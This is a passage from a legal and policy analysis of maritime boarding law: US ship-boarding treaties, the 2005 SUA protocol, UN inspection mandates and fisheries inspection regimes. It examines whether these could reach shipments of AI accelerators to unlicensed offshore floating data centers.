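| Bahamas | 11 August 2008 | 2 hours from the request, for nationality only | No consent |

The other seven partners are Croatia, Cyprus and Belize (signed in 2005), Malta and Mongolia (2007), and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2010). The Congressional Research Service describes two hours as the typical time allowed for refusing a boarding. The Marshall Islands and Bahamas texts are a reason not to assume that every partner accepted two hours, or deemed consent, so a warship's lawyers would have to check the terms of the treaty with the ship's flag state and whether it is in force. The Bahamas agreement was still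 not in force in February 2011, two and a half years after it was signed.

### How much shipping they reach

Most of the shipping covered by the agreements is registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest registries by tonnage. Liberia's registry was the second largest when the country signed in 2004. Its foreign minister, Sara Beysolow Nyanti, now says it is the largest, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*.

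The United States also chose its partners sensibly. A 2012 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that ships under flags of convenience accounted for more than 70 percent of reported sea shipments of destabilizing military equipment, dual-use goods and narcotics over two decades. The leading flags of convenience in these shipments were Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras, and all but Honduras have signed boarding agreements.

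The coverage looks much thinner when counted by registry instead of by ship. The Congressional Research Service counted 35 countries with open registries in 2018. Ten of them had signed an agreement (Croatia, the eleventh partner, does not have an open registry). Six of the other 25 had at least endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative: Cambodia, Georgia, Honduras, Moldova, Sri Lanka and Vanuatu.

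Several large registries of other kinds also have no boarding agreement with the United States, including those of Hong Kong, Singapore, China, Greece and Japan. Singapore and Japan host exercises for the Proliferation Security Initiative and would probably answer an American request quickly without a treaty. China has stayed out of the initiative from the start, and neither it nor Hong Kong is likely to help the United States stop a cargo of chips.

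The share of world tonnage covered by the agreements would overstate what they could do against an offshore data center, because somebody supplying an unlawful platform can choose the ship's flag. A 10 MW platform might need only a few voyages to receive all its accelerators, and one ship under an uncooperative flag could make them all. The Congressional Research Service notes that ships easily switch between open registries to avoid tracking. UNCLOS limits flag changes during a voyage, but an owner can still choose a convenient flag before loading.

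### Little visible use for weapons

Belize's consent in the case of the Light shows that a request can succeed. The number of other requests is hard to know, since a registry has no obvious reason to announce that one of its ships was under suspicion.

The drug agreements are used far more often than the weapons agreements because the Coast Guard routinely patrols for smugglers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. Its officers know the procedure and are familiar to their counterparts in other governments. A registry that hears about a suspected weapons cargo once in several years has much less practice. The Marshall Islands agreement partly allows for this by requiring the two governments to evaluate how it is working at least once a year, but a meeting is a poor substitute for regular cases. Shipments to a floating data center would probably resemble weapons cargoes in being rare, valuable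 and hard to tell apart from lawful trade.

The United States has continued to cooperate with Liberia, the largest registry, but on other matters. The two countries have since signed a shiprider agreement, after negotiations that began in 2024. *Liberia, U.S. Sign Landmark Shiprider Agreement to Boost Maritime Security*, from Liberia's Ministry of Information, describes the agreement's purpose as securing Liberia's own waters, with an emphasis on illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy. The agreement gives the two coast guards a working relationship, but it does not widen the list of cargoes for which the United States may ask to board a Liberian ship far from those waters.

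### Why registries agreed

The registries had commercial reasons to cooperate. In 2004 the Panamanian and Liberian flags ranked first and second by tonnage among ships visiting American ports, and shipowners would soon leave a flag that caused them trouble in those ports. The Liberian registry helped draft its country's agreement and welcomed the result, according to MarineLink. A State Department spokesman said the agreement sent "a strong signal to proliferators", praise that was useful to a registry with a reputation for asking few questions.

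Liberia may also have had a less comfortable reason to sign. *Agreement gives US Navy search rights over thousands of ships*, an Associated Press report by Edward Harris (2004), cited analysts who thought the United States was already boarding ships more or less at will, so that the agreement mainly put existing practice on a legal footing. If they were right, refusing to sign would have left Liberia with boardings that followed no agreed procedure.

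Liberia was also in a very weak position. A transitional government had taken office in October 2003, after a civil war. In February 2004, the month Liberia signed its boarding agreement, a donor conference pledged it more than $522 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liberia*. A government that depended on foreign donors for reconstruction was poorly placed to refuse a request from Washington, though the timing does not prove a bargain and the aid had an obvious purpose of its own.

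The agreements are formally reciprocal, though this has little practical effect. The Marshall Islands may ask to board American ships, but the only force its agreement names for this is the National Police, which is unlikely to stop an American freighter in the Pacific.

The objection that small states had little choice is strongest for Liberia, but comparing the texts weakens it. The Marshall Islands, which depends heavily on the United States, got four hours to answer a boarding request instead of two. The Bahamas avoided deemed consent and added a reference to non-intervention in domestic affairs. It also got a clause that lets the US Navy stand in for the Coast Guard only with notice and Bahamian approval. A government with no bargaining power would not have obtained these changes. Under all four texts, the registry can also refuse a particular boarding if it answers in time.

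A registry could probably bargain over the terms, but refusing to negotiate would have been expensive. It is reasonable to expect something similar if the United States asked for an agreement on AI hardware. However, registries had little to lose in 2004 by opposing nuclear smuggling, whereas restrictions on chips would put them between the United States and China, whose shipowners are also their customers.

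### Adding accelerators and power equipment

In the U.S. Department of State's text of the Marshall Islands agreement, "related materials" can be goods or technology "of whatever nature or type", if they are related to weapons of mass destruction and bound for someone who will use them to develop, make, use or deliver such weapons. The phrase is broad enough to cover an accelerator or a generator, but the destination limits it. As under the initiative's principles, chips bound for a warhead laboratory would qualify, and the generator that powers the laboratory might too, but chips bound for the offshore platform would not.

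The Bahamas agreement instead defines related materials as items that appear on either country's national control list, fall under relevant multilateral arrangements or have been agreed between the two governments, so long as they "could be used" for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An item's destination is not part of the test. The United States already controls exports of advanced accelerators, and weapons designers could use them for simulations. A government lawyer could therefore argue that accelerators are related materials under this text, even if the buyer had no interest in weapons.

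Even then, the Bahamas agreement would cover only the "illicit" transport of such items, and it does not define the term. A breach of American export law might be enough, or the Bahamas might insist on a breach of its own law. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would also be awkward to regulate data centers through a weapons agreement whose drafters almost certainly did not have this cargo in mind. Ordinary generators would be harder to include, because most are unlikely to appear on a control list.

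Adding accelerators to "related materials" in the Marshall Islands agreement would not be enough to reach the platform, because the agreement, like the initiative, requires a sender or recipient "of proliferation concern". An amendment would also need to cover a second kind of recipient, such as the operator of a floating data center that lacks a required authorization. It would need a threshold in H100-equivalents, to exclude a few servers for a cruise ship, and a description of the power equipment. The obvious drafting would tie both the accelerators and the power equipment to their destination, as the present text does for weapons. The rules on requests, deadlines and silence could stay as they are.

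Interdiction would then depend mostly on proving where the cargo is going. Centrifuge parts look suspicious anywhere, but servers bound for an unlawful platform look the same as servers bound for a bank. A boarding party could check the consignee and question the crew, though the ship's route might be better evidence. A boarding request has to name the port of destination, and a freighter carrying accelerators to a point in the open ocean has no such port.

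The parties could also leave the weapons agreement alone and sign a new one that copies its Article 4, much as the weapons agreements copied the drug ones. This seems better because a registry could then agree to a longer deadline for chips than for warheads, or to drop deemed consent for chips alone, and a dispute over AI would not affect the arrangements for nuclear cargo. The parties would still have to define an unlawful shipment, and no convention on AI hardware exists to supply a definition, as one did for the drug agreements.

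The registry would mainly gain American goodwill. It would also get a fixed procedure, with stated reasons and a right to refuse, instead of improvised pressure whenever Washington worried about a ship. A registry that wanted to avoid registering floating data centers with poor safety or legal records might see some value in being known for it.

Signing would mainly strain a flag state's relations with shipowners. Servers are ordinary commercial freight, and a container line would not want a warship to stop a vessel carrying thousands of containers because a few held accelerators. Defining the covered destinations narrowly would keep such boardings rare. Some owners might still move their ships to the flag of a state that had not signed, and the registry would lose their fees while the suspect cargo sailed outside the agreement. The first registry to sign would be most exposed to this, so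 Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands would have good reason to insist on signing together.

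## The 2005 protocol to the SUA Convention

In October 1985 four armed stowaways hijacked the Italian cruise liner Achille Lauro and killed an American passenger. The attack was not piracy under UNCLOS, whose definition requires private motives and a second ship. States responded in 1988 with the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (SUA Convention), which gave them a legal basis for prosecuting violence at sea that the piracy rules did not cover (Hamid and Win, *Assessing the Viability of the 2005 Protocol to the Convention*, 2012).

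The 1988 convention dealt with violence against ships and the people aboard, so carrying a weapon to a buyer was not an offence under it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States led more than three years of negotiations to extend it at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. IMO's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), adopted on 14 October 2005, makes it a crime to transport certain weapons-related cargoes by sea and sets up a procedure for boarding ships suspected of doing so. Parties read the two texts as a single treaty, so the new articles are numbered to fit between the old ones, for example 3bis and 8bis.

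### Four kinds of cargo

The first half of Article 3bis covers terrorism using ships, such as releasing a BCN weapon (the protocol's term for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon) to intimidate a population or coerce a government. The second half makes it an offence to "unlawfully and intentionally" transport any of these cargoes on board a ship, but only if the person has the knowledge or intention listed in the right-hand column.

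| Cargo | What the transporter must know or intend |
|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | Knows that somebody intends to use it, or threaten to use it, to cause death or serious injury or damage, in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government or international organization |
| A BCN weapon | Knows that it is one |
| Uranium, plutonium and similar nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the fissionable kinds | Knows that somebody intends it for a nuclear explosive, or for nuclear work outside a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency |
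| Equipment, materials, software or related technology that "significantly contributes" to designing, making or delivering a BCN weapon | Intends that it will serve that purpose |

The definition of a BCN weapon depends partly on purpose. Germs and toxins qualify only in "types and quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective uses, so a vaccine laboratory can still receive samples by sea. Toxic chemicals do not qualify if they are intended for industry, medicine or research and the amounts suit that purpose.

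The protocol also defines "transport" narrowly, as initiating, arranging or exercising effective control over the movement of an item, including the authority to decide about it. According to the State Department's analysis for the Senate, published in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols of 2005 to the Convention Concerning Safety of Maritime Navigation* (2007), a sailor who merely knows about an illegal cargo commits no offence, and most sailors would not know, because containers usually arrive sealed. The people at risk of prosecution are shippers, brokers and owners, and occasionally a complicit master.

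### "Significantly contributes"

The fourth row matters most for computing hardware because it covers goods with ordinary uses. The protocol does not list these goods or define "significantly". New technology therefore can't make the clause obsolete, but a shipping company has no list to check its cargo against, and courts in two countries could reasonably disagree about whether the clause covers a given machine.

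The clause makes up for its breadth with a demanding mental element. In the third row it is enough that the transporter knows what somebody else has in mind. In the fourth row the transporter must personally intend the weapons use. The State Department thought a prosecutor would have to prove three things against a seafarer, for example:

1. that he knew what the item was;
2. that he deliberately arranged or controlled its movement, say by smuggling it into a container;
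3. that he intended it for the design, manufacture or delivery of a BCN weapon.

A freight forwarder who knows that his customer designs nerve-gas shells, but who cares only about his fee, probably lacks the intention that the fourth row requires. He may still be liable under Article 3quater, which covers accomplices and anyone who intentionally contributes to an offence by a group while knowing what the group means to do. The customer does have the weapons intention, and because arranging a movement counts as transport, he can commit the main offence by ordering the shipment.

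The So San case shows how much the clause leaves out. The ship's North Korean Scuds could have carried BCN warheads, but Yemen said it wanted them for its own forces, and a missile with a conventional warhead does not deliver a BCN weapon. Without evidence that somebody planned to arm them with chemical, biological or nuclear warheads, shipping them would not have been an offence under the 2005 protocol either.

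### The exemption for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other parties from acquiring them. Negotiators of the SUA protocol did not want to criminalize shipments that the NPT allows, so Article 3bis exempts some transport of the nuclear material and equipment in the third row, and of the nuclear part of the fourth. The exemption applies only if the cargo moves to or from the territory of an NPT party, or under its control, and the transfer does not breach that party's NPT obligations. If the cargo is for the delivery system of an NPT party's nuclear weapon, the NPT must also allow that party to have the weapon.

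In the State Department's examples, nuclear material bound for one of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states is exempt whether or not it will be under international safeguards there. The exemption can also cover a sale to a state outside the NPT if the material is for peaceful purposes and under safeguards.

As a result, shipping the same equipment can be legal or criminal depending on the destination country. There is no such exemption for biological and chemical weapons, which are banned by treaty for every party. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT and are not parties to the SUA protocol. The exemption is unlikely to have made the protocol more attractive to them, though it may not be why they stayed out.

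### Transporting fugitives

Article 3ter makes it an offence to transport someone by ship knowing that they have committed a crime under the SUA Convention or one of nine listed treaties, and intending to help them escape prosecution. The treaties cover crimes such as aircraft hijacking, hostage-taking, and terrorist bombing and financing. According to the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate document, the article is meant to cover people who help a terrorist flee after a crime is over, since rules on accomplices may already cover those who help during it.

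The narrow meaning of "transport" applies here too, so a ferry captain who unknowingly carries a bomber commits no offence. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden declared that they would apply the article in line with domestic rules that excuse the fugitive's relatives, and France also reserved the right not to punish transport where the fugitive's own crime was a lesser one.

Article 3ter would not apply to a boat operator carrying a technician to work on an unlicensed floating data center unless the technician had already committed one of the listed crimes and the trip was meant to help him evade prosecution.

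### A boarding request, step by step

Suppose a US Coast Guard cutter meets a Greek freighter 300 nautical miles from land and suspects that it is carrying nerve gas ingredients to a terrorist group. Greece and the United States have no ship-boarding agreement, but both are parties to the protocol, so Article 8bis applies. The freighter is seaward of every state's territorial sea, as the article requires. The Americans must also have reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship or someone on board has been, is or is about to be involved in an offence under the convention.

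First they ask Greece to confirm that the freighter is Greek. The request should contain much the same details as a request under the Marshall Islands agreement. Greece must acknowledge it immediately and respond "as expeditiously as possible". Each party names an authority to deal with such requests, and the IMO passes the contact details to the other parties.

If Greece confirms the ship's nationality, the Americans ask for authorization to board, search the ship, its cargo and the people aboard, and question them. Greece then has to choose one of four answers:

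- authorize the boarding, on conditions if it likes;
- board and search the ship with its own officers;
- board and search it together with the Americans;
- decline.

The flag state does not have to justify a refusal, and the article prohibits the requesting state from boarding "without the express authorization of the flag State". Both governments must also consider whether they could act more safely in the next port, where most known interdictions have taken place.

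A flag state can loosen the rule of express consent by sending either of two notifications to IMO's Secretary-General. The first creates deemed consent. If the flag state does not respond within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm nationality, the requesting state may board and search the ship and question those on board. The Marshall Islands had accepted the same four-hour period, also counted from acknowledgement, in its agreement with the United States fourteen months earlier. Under either instrument, a flag state could avoid deemed consent by never acknowledging the request.

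The second notification gives other parties standing consent to board and search the flag state's ships on reasonable suspicion. A state can withdraw either notification at any time. Neither notification permits more than boarding, searching and questioning, so the boarding party must get the flag state's authorization to detain the ship. The article also limits the use of force and requires compensation for unfounded or unlawful measures.

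In the State Department's view, the procedure spares governments from negotiating each boarding from scratch while a suspect ship sails on. That is useful, but a flag state that doesn't want to cooperate can join and still refuse every request. Denmark also limited the effect of its consent, declaring in 2018 that its authorization means only that Denmark will not complain of an infringement of its sovereignty, and that it cannot empower another state to take legal action on its behalf.

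### Does the four-hour rule override the flag state?

Hamid and Win consider the four-hour clause the main reason so few states had joined the protocol by 2012. As they read it, a requesting state that gets no answer within four hours can notify IMO's Secretary-General, who then authorizes the boarding. They object that this conflicts with the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction and treats silence as consent, which they consider unacceptable to any sovereign state. They recommend deleting the clause.

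This reading reverses who notifies whom. Under the treaty text, the flag state notifies the Secretary-General, "upon or after" joining, about "ships flying its flag". The Secretary-General receives the notification but cannot authorize anything. If the flag state has sent no notification, its silence for four hours or longer gives nobody a right to board under the protocol. In its analysis, the State Department interprets the clause the same way, describing both kinds of advance consent as optional and adding that the United States would give neither.

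A state that opts in is exercising its jurisdiction in advance, much as Panama and Liberia did when they accepted two-hour limits in their agreements with the United States. It would be odd to call this a violation of the flag state's authority, because the flag state can cancel its consent by letter.

The criticism probably originated in the negotiations. China argued that the duty to respond as quickly as possible was enough, and that a fixed limit was impractical because governments work in different time zones and have different public holidays. Hamid and Win report that most delegates found a time limit unnecessary or too rigid. The IMO records they cite for these objections date from 2004 and May 2005, before the conference adopted the final text in October 2005. Judging from these dates, the delegates may have been objecting to a limit that would have bound everyone, and the opt-in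 clause looks like the resulting compromise.

The criticism has some force for small flag states, which may come under pressure to opt in. Once they have, foreign officers could search one of their ships before any official at home has looked at the evidence, and China's point about holidays and time zones would apply to them. These are reasons for flag states to think carefully before they sign a notification, or to staff the office that receives boarding requests, but they do not show that the protocol overrides any state. Article 8bis already invites parties to conclude bilateral boarding agreements, the solution Hamid and Win prefer.

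### Who has joined

The protocol needed twelve states to enter into force. The twelfth, Nauru, acceded on 29 April 2010, and the protocol took effect ninety days later, on 28 July. The United Nations registration record lists all twelve, including Spain, the Marshall Islands and two landlocked countries, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. By October 2012 the protocol had 22 parties, compared with 160 for the original SUA Convention. Hamid and Win correctly note that most of the 22 were not major maritime countries, although the 22 included Panama and the Marshall Islands.

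The number has since risen to 55, based on a count of the states listed in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*). The United States ratified in August 2015, almost ten years after signing. France, Germany, Greece, Norway, Denmark, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also parties. Growth has slowed, with only four states joining since the start of 2021: Iraq, Barbados, Cyprus and, in June 2026, Somalia.

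The states that have not joined matter more for shipping. Liberia, China, Russia, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea are not parties. The United Kingdom, Italy and Australia signed in 2006 or 2007 but have not ratified. Of the eleven states that signed ship-boarding agreements with the United States, only five have joined the protocol: Panama, the Marshall Islands, Cyprus, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. To board a Liberian or Bahamian ship, the United States would still have to rely on its bilateral agreement with the flag state or on informal consent.

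The protocol therefore expands coverage mainly by giving more states a way to request boardings. France, Spain or New Zealand, for example, can use its procedure to ask Panama or the Marshall Islands for permission to board, without each having to negotiate its own treaty. The United States can also use it to request boardings of ships from countries with which it has no boarding agreement, such as Greece.

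It is harder to establish which states have opted into deemed or standing consent. Overheid.nl reproduces declarations and reservations by nine parties (Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Qatar, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States), and none grants either form of consent. This evidence is only suggestive, because states send these notifications to IMO and the Dutch database may not record them. A warship's lawyers would have to check with IMO before treating four hours without a reply as consent.

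There is also little record of boardings under the protocol. Hamid and Win, writing two years after it took effect, describe none. Outsiders might find it hard to recognize such a boarding, because Article 8bis leaves every other lawful ground for boarding intact. If Panama let the Coast Guard search a ship, a press release might mention only Panama's consent, which it could have given under the protocol, under its bilateral agreement or over the phone.

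### A floating data center as a "ship"

UNCLOS has no general definition of a ship, but Article 1 of the 2005 SUA text defines one as "a vessel of any type whatsoever not permanently attached to the sea-bed", including submersibles and "any other floating craft". The definition does not require an engine, a crew or a cargo hold. Unanchored platforms, such as the wave-powered structures Panthalassa plans to set adrift in the Pacific, would probably qualify.

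A moored platform is a closer case. Chains and anchors attach it to the seabed, but usually not permanently, since the operator can release the lines and tow the platform away. An operator who wanted to avoid the definition of a ship could argue that a mooring designed to last for decades is permanent. The word "permanently" would probably count against this argument as long as the platform could still float off, but no court seems to have decided this for a data center.

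Under Article 4 of IMO's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), however, a ship is covered only if its current or planned voyage takes it into, across or out of waters outside a single state's territorial sea, or if the suspect is found in the territory of another party. A barge under tow to a mid-ocean site clearly meets the voyage requirement, but one that has been moored there for three years with no plans to leave may not. Article 2 also excludes ships that have been withdrawn from navigation or laid up, and the owner of an old tanker converted into a data center could argue that this exclusion applies.

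These doubts matter less for deliveries, because the freighter that brings the accelerators is a ship under any definition, and it is navigating. If the platform counts as a ship and flies the flag of a party, a foreign state could also use Article 8bis to ask for permission to board it. But that state would have to suspect one of the convention's offences, and the transport offences require somebody to be moving something. That would include towing out a barge with its servers already installed, but not running the servers at a fixed mooring.

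Platforms permanently fixed to the seabed come under a separate treaty, the protocol on fixed platforms on the continental shelf, which states adopted in 1988 and revised in 2005. It makes terrorist attacks on or from such platforms an offence, including attacks with BCN weapons. The SUA articles it incorporates, listed in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, do not include Articles 3bis, 3ter or 8bis. The revised protocol has its own version of the terrorism half of 3bis, but no transport offences or boarding procedure, which the State Department considered irrelevant to fixed platforms.

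This makes sense for an oil rig, which carries no cargo and falls under the coastal state's jurisdiction. The same is true of a data center on a disused gas platform in the Gulf of Mexico, because the United States could send inspectors under its own law. The supply boats serving it would still be ships. The only real gap is a structure fixed to the seabed beyond every continental shelf, which would not count as a ship because it is attached to the seabed and would be too far out for the fixed-platforms protocol to cover. Building one in such deep water would be difficult, so an operator looking for legal cover is much more likely to use a floating structure.

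### Accelerators bound for weapons design

No government appears to have tried applying Article 3bis to accelerators, so what follows is a reading of its wording.

A shipment of several thousand accelerators to a secret warhead laboratory in a non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the NPT could fall only under the fourth row of the table, because the chips are neither BCN weapons nor designed for processing plutonium. "Equipment" plainly covers them, and "design" covers simulating a warhead. The defence would contest "significantly", because governments designed nuclear weapons long before these chips existed. A prosecutor could reply that the clause does not require the equipment to be indispensable, and that a laboratory unable to test its weapons openly depends heavily on simulation. The prosecution's case seems much stronger for a cluster of thousands of chips than for a single server.

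The person who arranged the shipment must also have intended that use. That intent would show in emails with the laboratory rather than in the cargo. The NPT exemption would not help him, because receiving equipment to build a bomb is contrary to the state's promise not to acquire one.

If the same chips went to a weapons laboratory in the United States or China, both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, the exemption would normally apply and there would be no offence. The exemption is less certain for a recipient outside the NPT. The chips would almost certainly leave from the port of an NPT party, and the exemption depends on whether the transfer breaches that party's obligations. Article I of the NPT, which binds the nuclear-weapon states, broadly bans helping others to build nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that exported the chips could therefore argue that it had broken no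 NPT obligation and that the exemption applied. A court might well reject this argument because it would make the clause ineffective against the buyers it seems aimed at, but the wording does not rule it out.

This problem does not arise for biological weapons, because the exemption does not cover them. If the operators of an offshore platform planned to use a model to design a pathogen as a weapon, shipping them accelerators with that intention would fall under Article 3bis. Shipping a disk with the model's weights would too, since the clause covers software. Sending the weights by satellite would not, because that is not transport on board a ship. The protocol fits this case better than the Proliferation Security Initiative because it explicitly mentions design and software, and because nobody has to decide whether the recipient is "of proliferation concern".

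### Accelerators bound for commercial training

The freighter described earlier is carrying several thousand accelerators to a 10 MW platform on the high seas. The platform's operator wants to train a general-purpose model and sell access to it. The first three rows of the table do not apply to this shipment. The fourth does not apply either, because the buyer does not plan to design a weapon and the shipper does not intend the chips for one.

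Article 3bis has no offence of supplying an unauthorized data center, so it does not matter that the platform is unlicensed. The chance that the finished model might one day help a customer with weapons work is also not enough, because the shipper's intention counts, and foreseeing that a product could be misused is not the same as intending the misuse. A government worried about the model's general capabilities would need a new offence.

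Unless it suspects an offence, a government has no basis under Article 8bis for asking to board a freighter, whatever flag the ship flies. The flag state could still consent to a boarding outside the protocol if asked. Presenting a chip shipment as a suspected weapons shipment would be risky, because a government that boards on unfounded grounds can owe compensation. Officers who honestly suspected weapons work might also board with permission and find servers for an ordinary AI company. If they noticed that the cargo had been exported illegally, the protocol would require them to tell the flag state promptly, but it would not let them hold the ship.

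## Boarding when the flag state refuses or the ship has no flag

The arrangements described so far all depend on the flag state's permission, given either for one boarding or in advance for many. A government that expects a refusal has a few other options. The UN Security Council can authorize boardings, states can accept inspections of their ships when they join a treaty, and a ship without a valid flag has no flag state whose permission is needed. Otherwise, a government would have to claim a right to use force in self-defense or war.

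### Security Council mandates

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorize boardings that Article 110 of UNCLOS would not allow. It has been cautious about doing so, even toward North Korea. Days after a North Korean nuclear test, the Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas, but only "with the consent of the flag State". A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a convenient port for inspection. If the flag state does neither, or the ship disobeys the order, a sanctions committee considers listing the ship, and the flag state must strike it off its register if it is listed. Even then, the resolution gives warships no right to board without the flag state's consent.

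UN Security Council *Resolution 2292* (2016) let states inspect ships suspected of breaking the arms embargo on Libya without the flag state's consent, as long as they first made "good-faith efforts" to get it.

| | North Korea (Resolution 2375) | Libya (Resolution 2292) |
|---|---|---|
| Where | High seas | High seas off Libya |
| Flag state's consent | Required | States must try to get it |
| If the flag state refuses | It must send the ship to port | The inspection may go ahead |
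| Banned goods found | States must seize and dispose of them | States must seize and dispose of them, and may divert the ship to a port that agrees |
| Duration | No end date | 12 months, renewable |

Both resolutions exclude ships with sovereign immunity and state that they do not establish customary law. A navy therefore cannot cite the Libyan rule as a precedent for boarding ships elsewhere.

The best-known dispute over the Libyan rule concerned the Roseline A, a Turkish-flagged cargo ship sailing from Yarimca in Turkey to Misrata in Libya. On 22 November 2020 Operation IRINI, the EU naval mission that enforced the embargo, asked Turkey for consent to inspect the ship. IRINI reported that it received no answer, so a team from the German frigate Hamburg boarded about 160 nautical miles north of Benghazi, with the master's cooperation. When Turkey refused permission, the team suspended its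 search. It had found no weapons when it left, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The M/V Roseline A Incident* (2020). GPIL's *Like pirates*, an account from the University of Bonn, adds that severe weather kept the team aboard until sunrise.

Turkey gives a different account in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020). It says its foreign ministry contacted the mission's legal department at 17:44 Turkish time, shortly before the boarding, and wrote that nobody could board without Turkey's clear consent and that Turkey had never accepted the four-hour rule in the 2005 SUA protocol. At 18:55 the legal department replied that an inspection could go ahead without consent once good-faith efforts had been made. Turkey claims that the inspection then continued for another five and a half hours. In another letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it accused the soldiers of using unnecessary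 force and mistreating the crew, and reserved the right to claim compensation.

Turkey was right that the protocol's four-hour rule applies only to flag states that opt in. But the mission was relying on Resolution 2292, which required only an effort to obtain consent, so it had the better legal argument on this point. The mission still stopped searching, most likely for political reasons, since Germany and Turkey are NATO allies and the EU was reluctant to search a Turkish ship against Turkey's wishes.

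Support for the Libyan mandate was already weakening. The 2024 renewal passed with nine votes, the minimum required, and six abstentions (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Security Council Renews Measures to Implement Arms Embargo Against Libya*, 2024). The last renewal, in November 2025, got 13 votes, with China and Russia abstaining, but lasted only six months (United Nations, *Security Council Renews Permission to Inspect Vessels Off Libya*, 2025). Security Council Report expected another vote (*May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026), but it never took place. Greece and France apparently chose not to ask for one (Libya Security Monitor, *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU*, 2026). The mission, EUNAVFOR MED IRINI (2026), confirmed that the resolution had not been in effect since 24 May 2026.

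The EU has since extended the mission to March 2029 and told it to help constrain Russia's sanctions-evading tankers, as Naval News' *EU Renews Operation IRINI to 2029, Targets Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports. An EU decision binds only EU members, so it cannot replace the lost authority over a Turkish ship. A separate UN power to inspect ships suspected of carrying illicit Libyan petroleum lasts until August 2027, according to the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL, 2026).

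A Security Council mandate for AI hardware would have to avoid a veto by China, Russia, the United States, Britain or France. China and Russia abstained when the Council voted on arms for Libya, but China would have far more at stake in a resolution on accelerators.

UN Security Council Resolution 2397 (2017) prohibits supplying North Korea with industrial machinery under customs codes 84 and 85, which include computers, chips and generators, regardless of their intended use. A shipment of accelerators to a floating data center run by North Korea would therefore probably be illegal today. States must seize a ship involved in banned trade if it is in their ports, and may do so in their territorial waters. But the resolution adds no power on the high seas, so a warship there would still need the flag state's consent to board.

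### Inspection by treaty: the Fish Stocks Agreement

States have accepted more intrusive inspections for tuna and squid than for weapons. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, in force since 2001, covers fish that migrate over long distances or move between coastal zones and the high seas. Regional organizations set the catch rules for these stocks.

Under Article 21, inspectors from a member of such an organization may board a fishing vessel in the organization's high-seas area to check whether it is following the rules. The inspecting state and the flag state must both be parties to the agreement, but the flag state need not belong to the organization. The inspectors do not have to ask the flag state's permission or suspect a violation, because the flag state consented to these boardings when it joined the agreement.

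Under Article 22, inspectors must show their credentials, notify the flag state when they board, let the master contact it, and leave promptly if they find no evidence of a serious violation. They may use force only when someone obstructs them or as far as their own safety requires. If a master refuses the inspection, the flag state must order him to accept it. If he still refuses, the flag state must suspend the vessel's authorization to fish and order it back to port.

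If the inspectors find clear grounds to believe the vessel broke the rules, they notify the flag state, which normally has three working days to respond. It can investigate itself or let the inspecting state do so. When the violation is serious, such as fishing without a license or concealing the ship's identity, and the flag state fails to respond or act, the inspectors may stay aboard and, where appropriate, have the vessel brought to port. The flag state can take over the case later. These powers go much further than the Marshall Islands agreement, which allows a search if the flag state doesn't respond, but never detention.

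Boarding powers still depend on ships cooperating at sea. In August 2022 a US Coast Guard cutter tried to inspect Chinese squid boats near the Galápagos under the rules of the South Pacific fisheries organization, to which China belongs. The Associated Press reported that three boats sped away, one of them after turning toward the cutter. China has signed the Fish Stocks Agreement but has not ratified it.

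Articles 21 and 22 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement apply only to fishing, so they could not be used to board a freighter carrying servers. They would work better as a model for inspecting the offshore platform than for inspecting the ships that supply it. A fishing vessel needs a license and does one regulated thing, so an inspector can compare its catch with its permit. A container ship carries other people's goods in thousands of boxes, and shipping companies would be unlikely to tolerate inspections made without grounds for suspicion. A treaty could more plausibly require every licensed floating data center to accept inspectors, who could bring a movable platform to port if its flag state ignored a serious breach. No such treaty exists, and a flag state that wanted to host unlicensed platforms would not join one.

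### Tankers without a valid flag

Article 110 allows a warship to board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, as Spain did with the So San. TRT World Research Centre's *Stretching the Law of the Sea*, on the American seizure of the tanker Skipper, describes a ship as stateless if it has no valid registration, uses several flags for convenience or flies a flag it is not entitled to.

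Most of the recent cases involve the shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil despite Western sanctions. Some of these ships falsely claim a flag. KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, lists seven tankers, from the Kiwala to the Tagor, that authorities stopped between April 2025 and May 2026 over doubts about their flags. The results of boardings in 2026 have varied widely.

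| Ship and date of boarding | Boarded by | Flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella 1, renamed Marinera, 7 January | United States | Claimed Guyana, then registered in Russia | Ship seized |
| Tifani and Majestic X, April | United States | Treated as stateless | US court proceedings to take the ships and their oil |
| Smyrtos, 14 June | Britain | Cameroon | Captain held for trial; ship still held in December |
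| Midag, 13 November | EU mission | Falsely claimed | Ship sailed on |
| Soufia 1, 1 December | EU mission | None | Ship sailed on |

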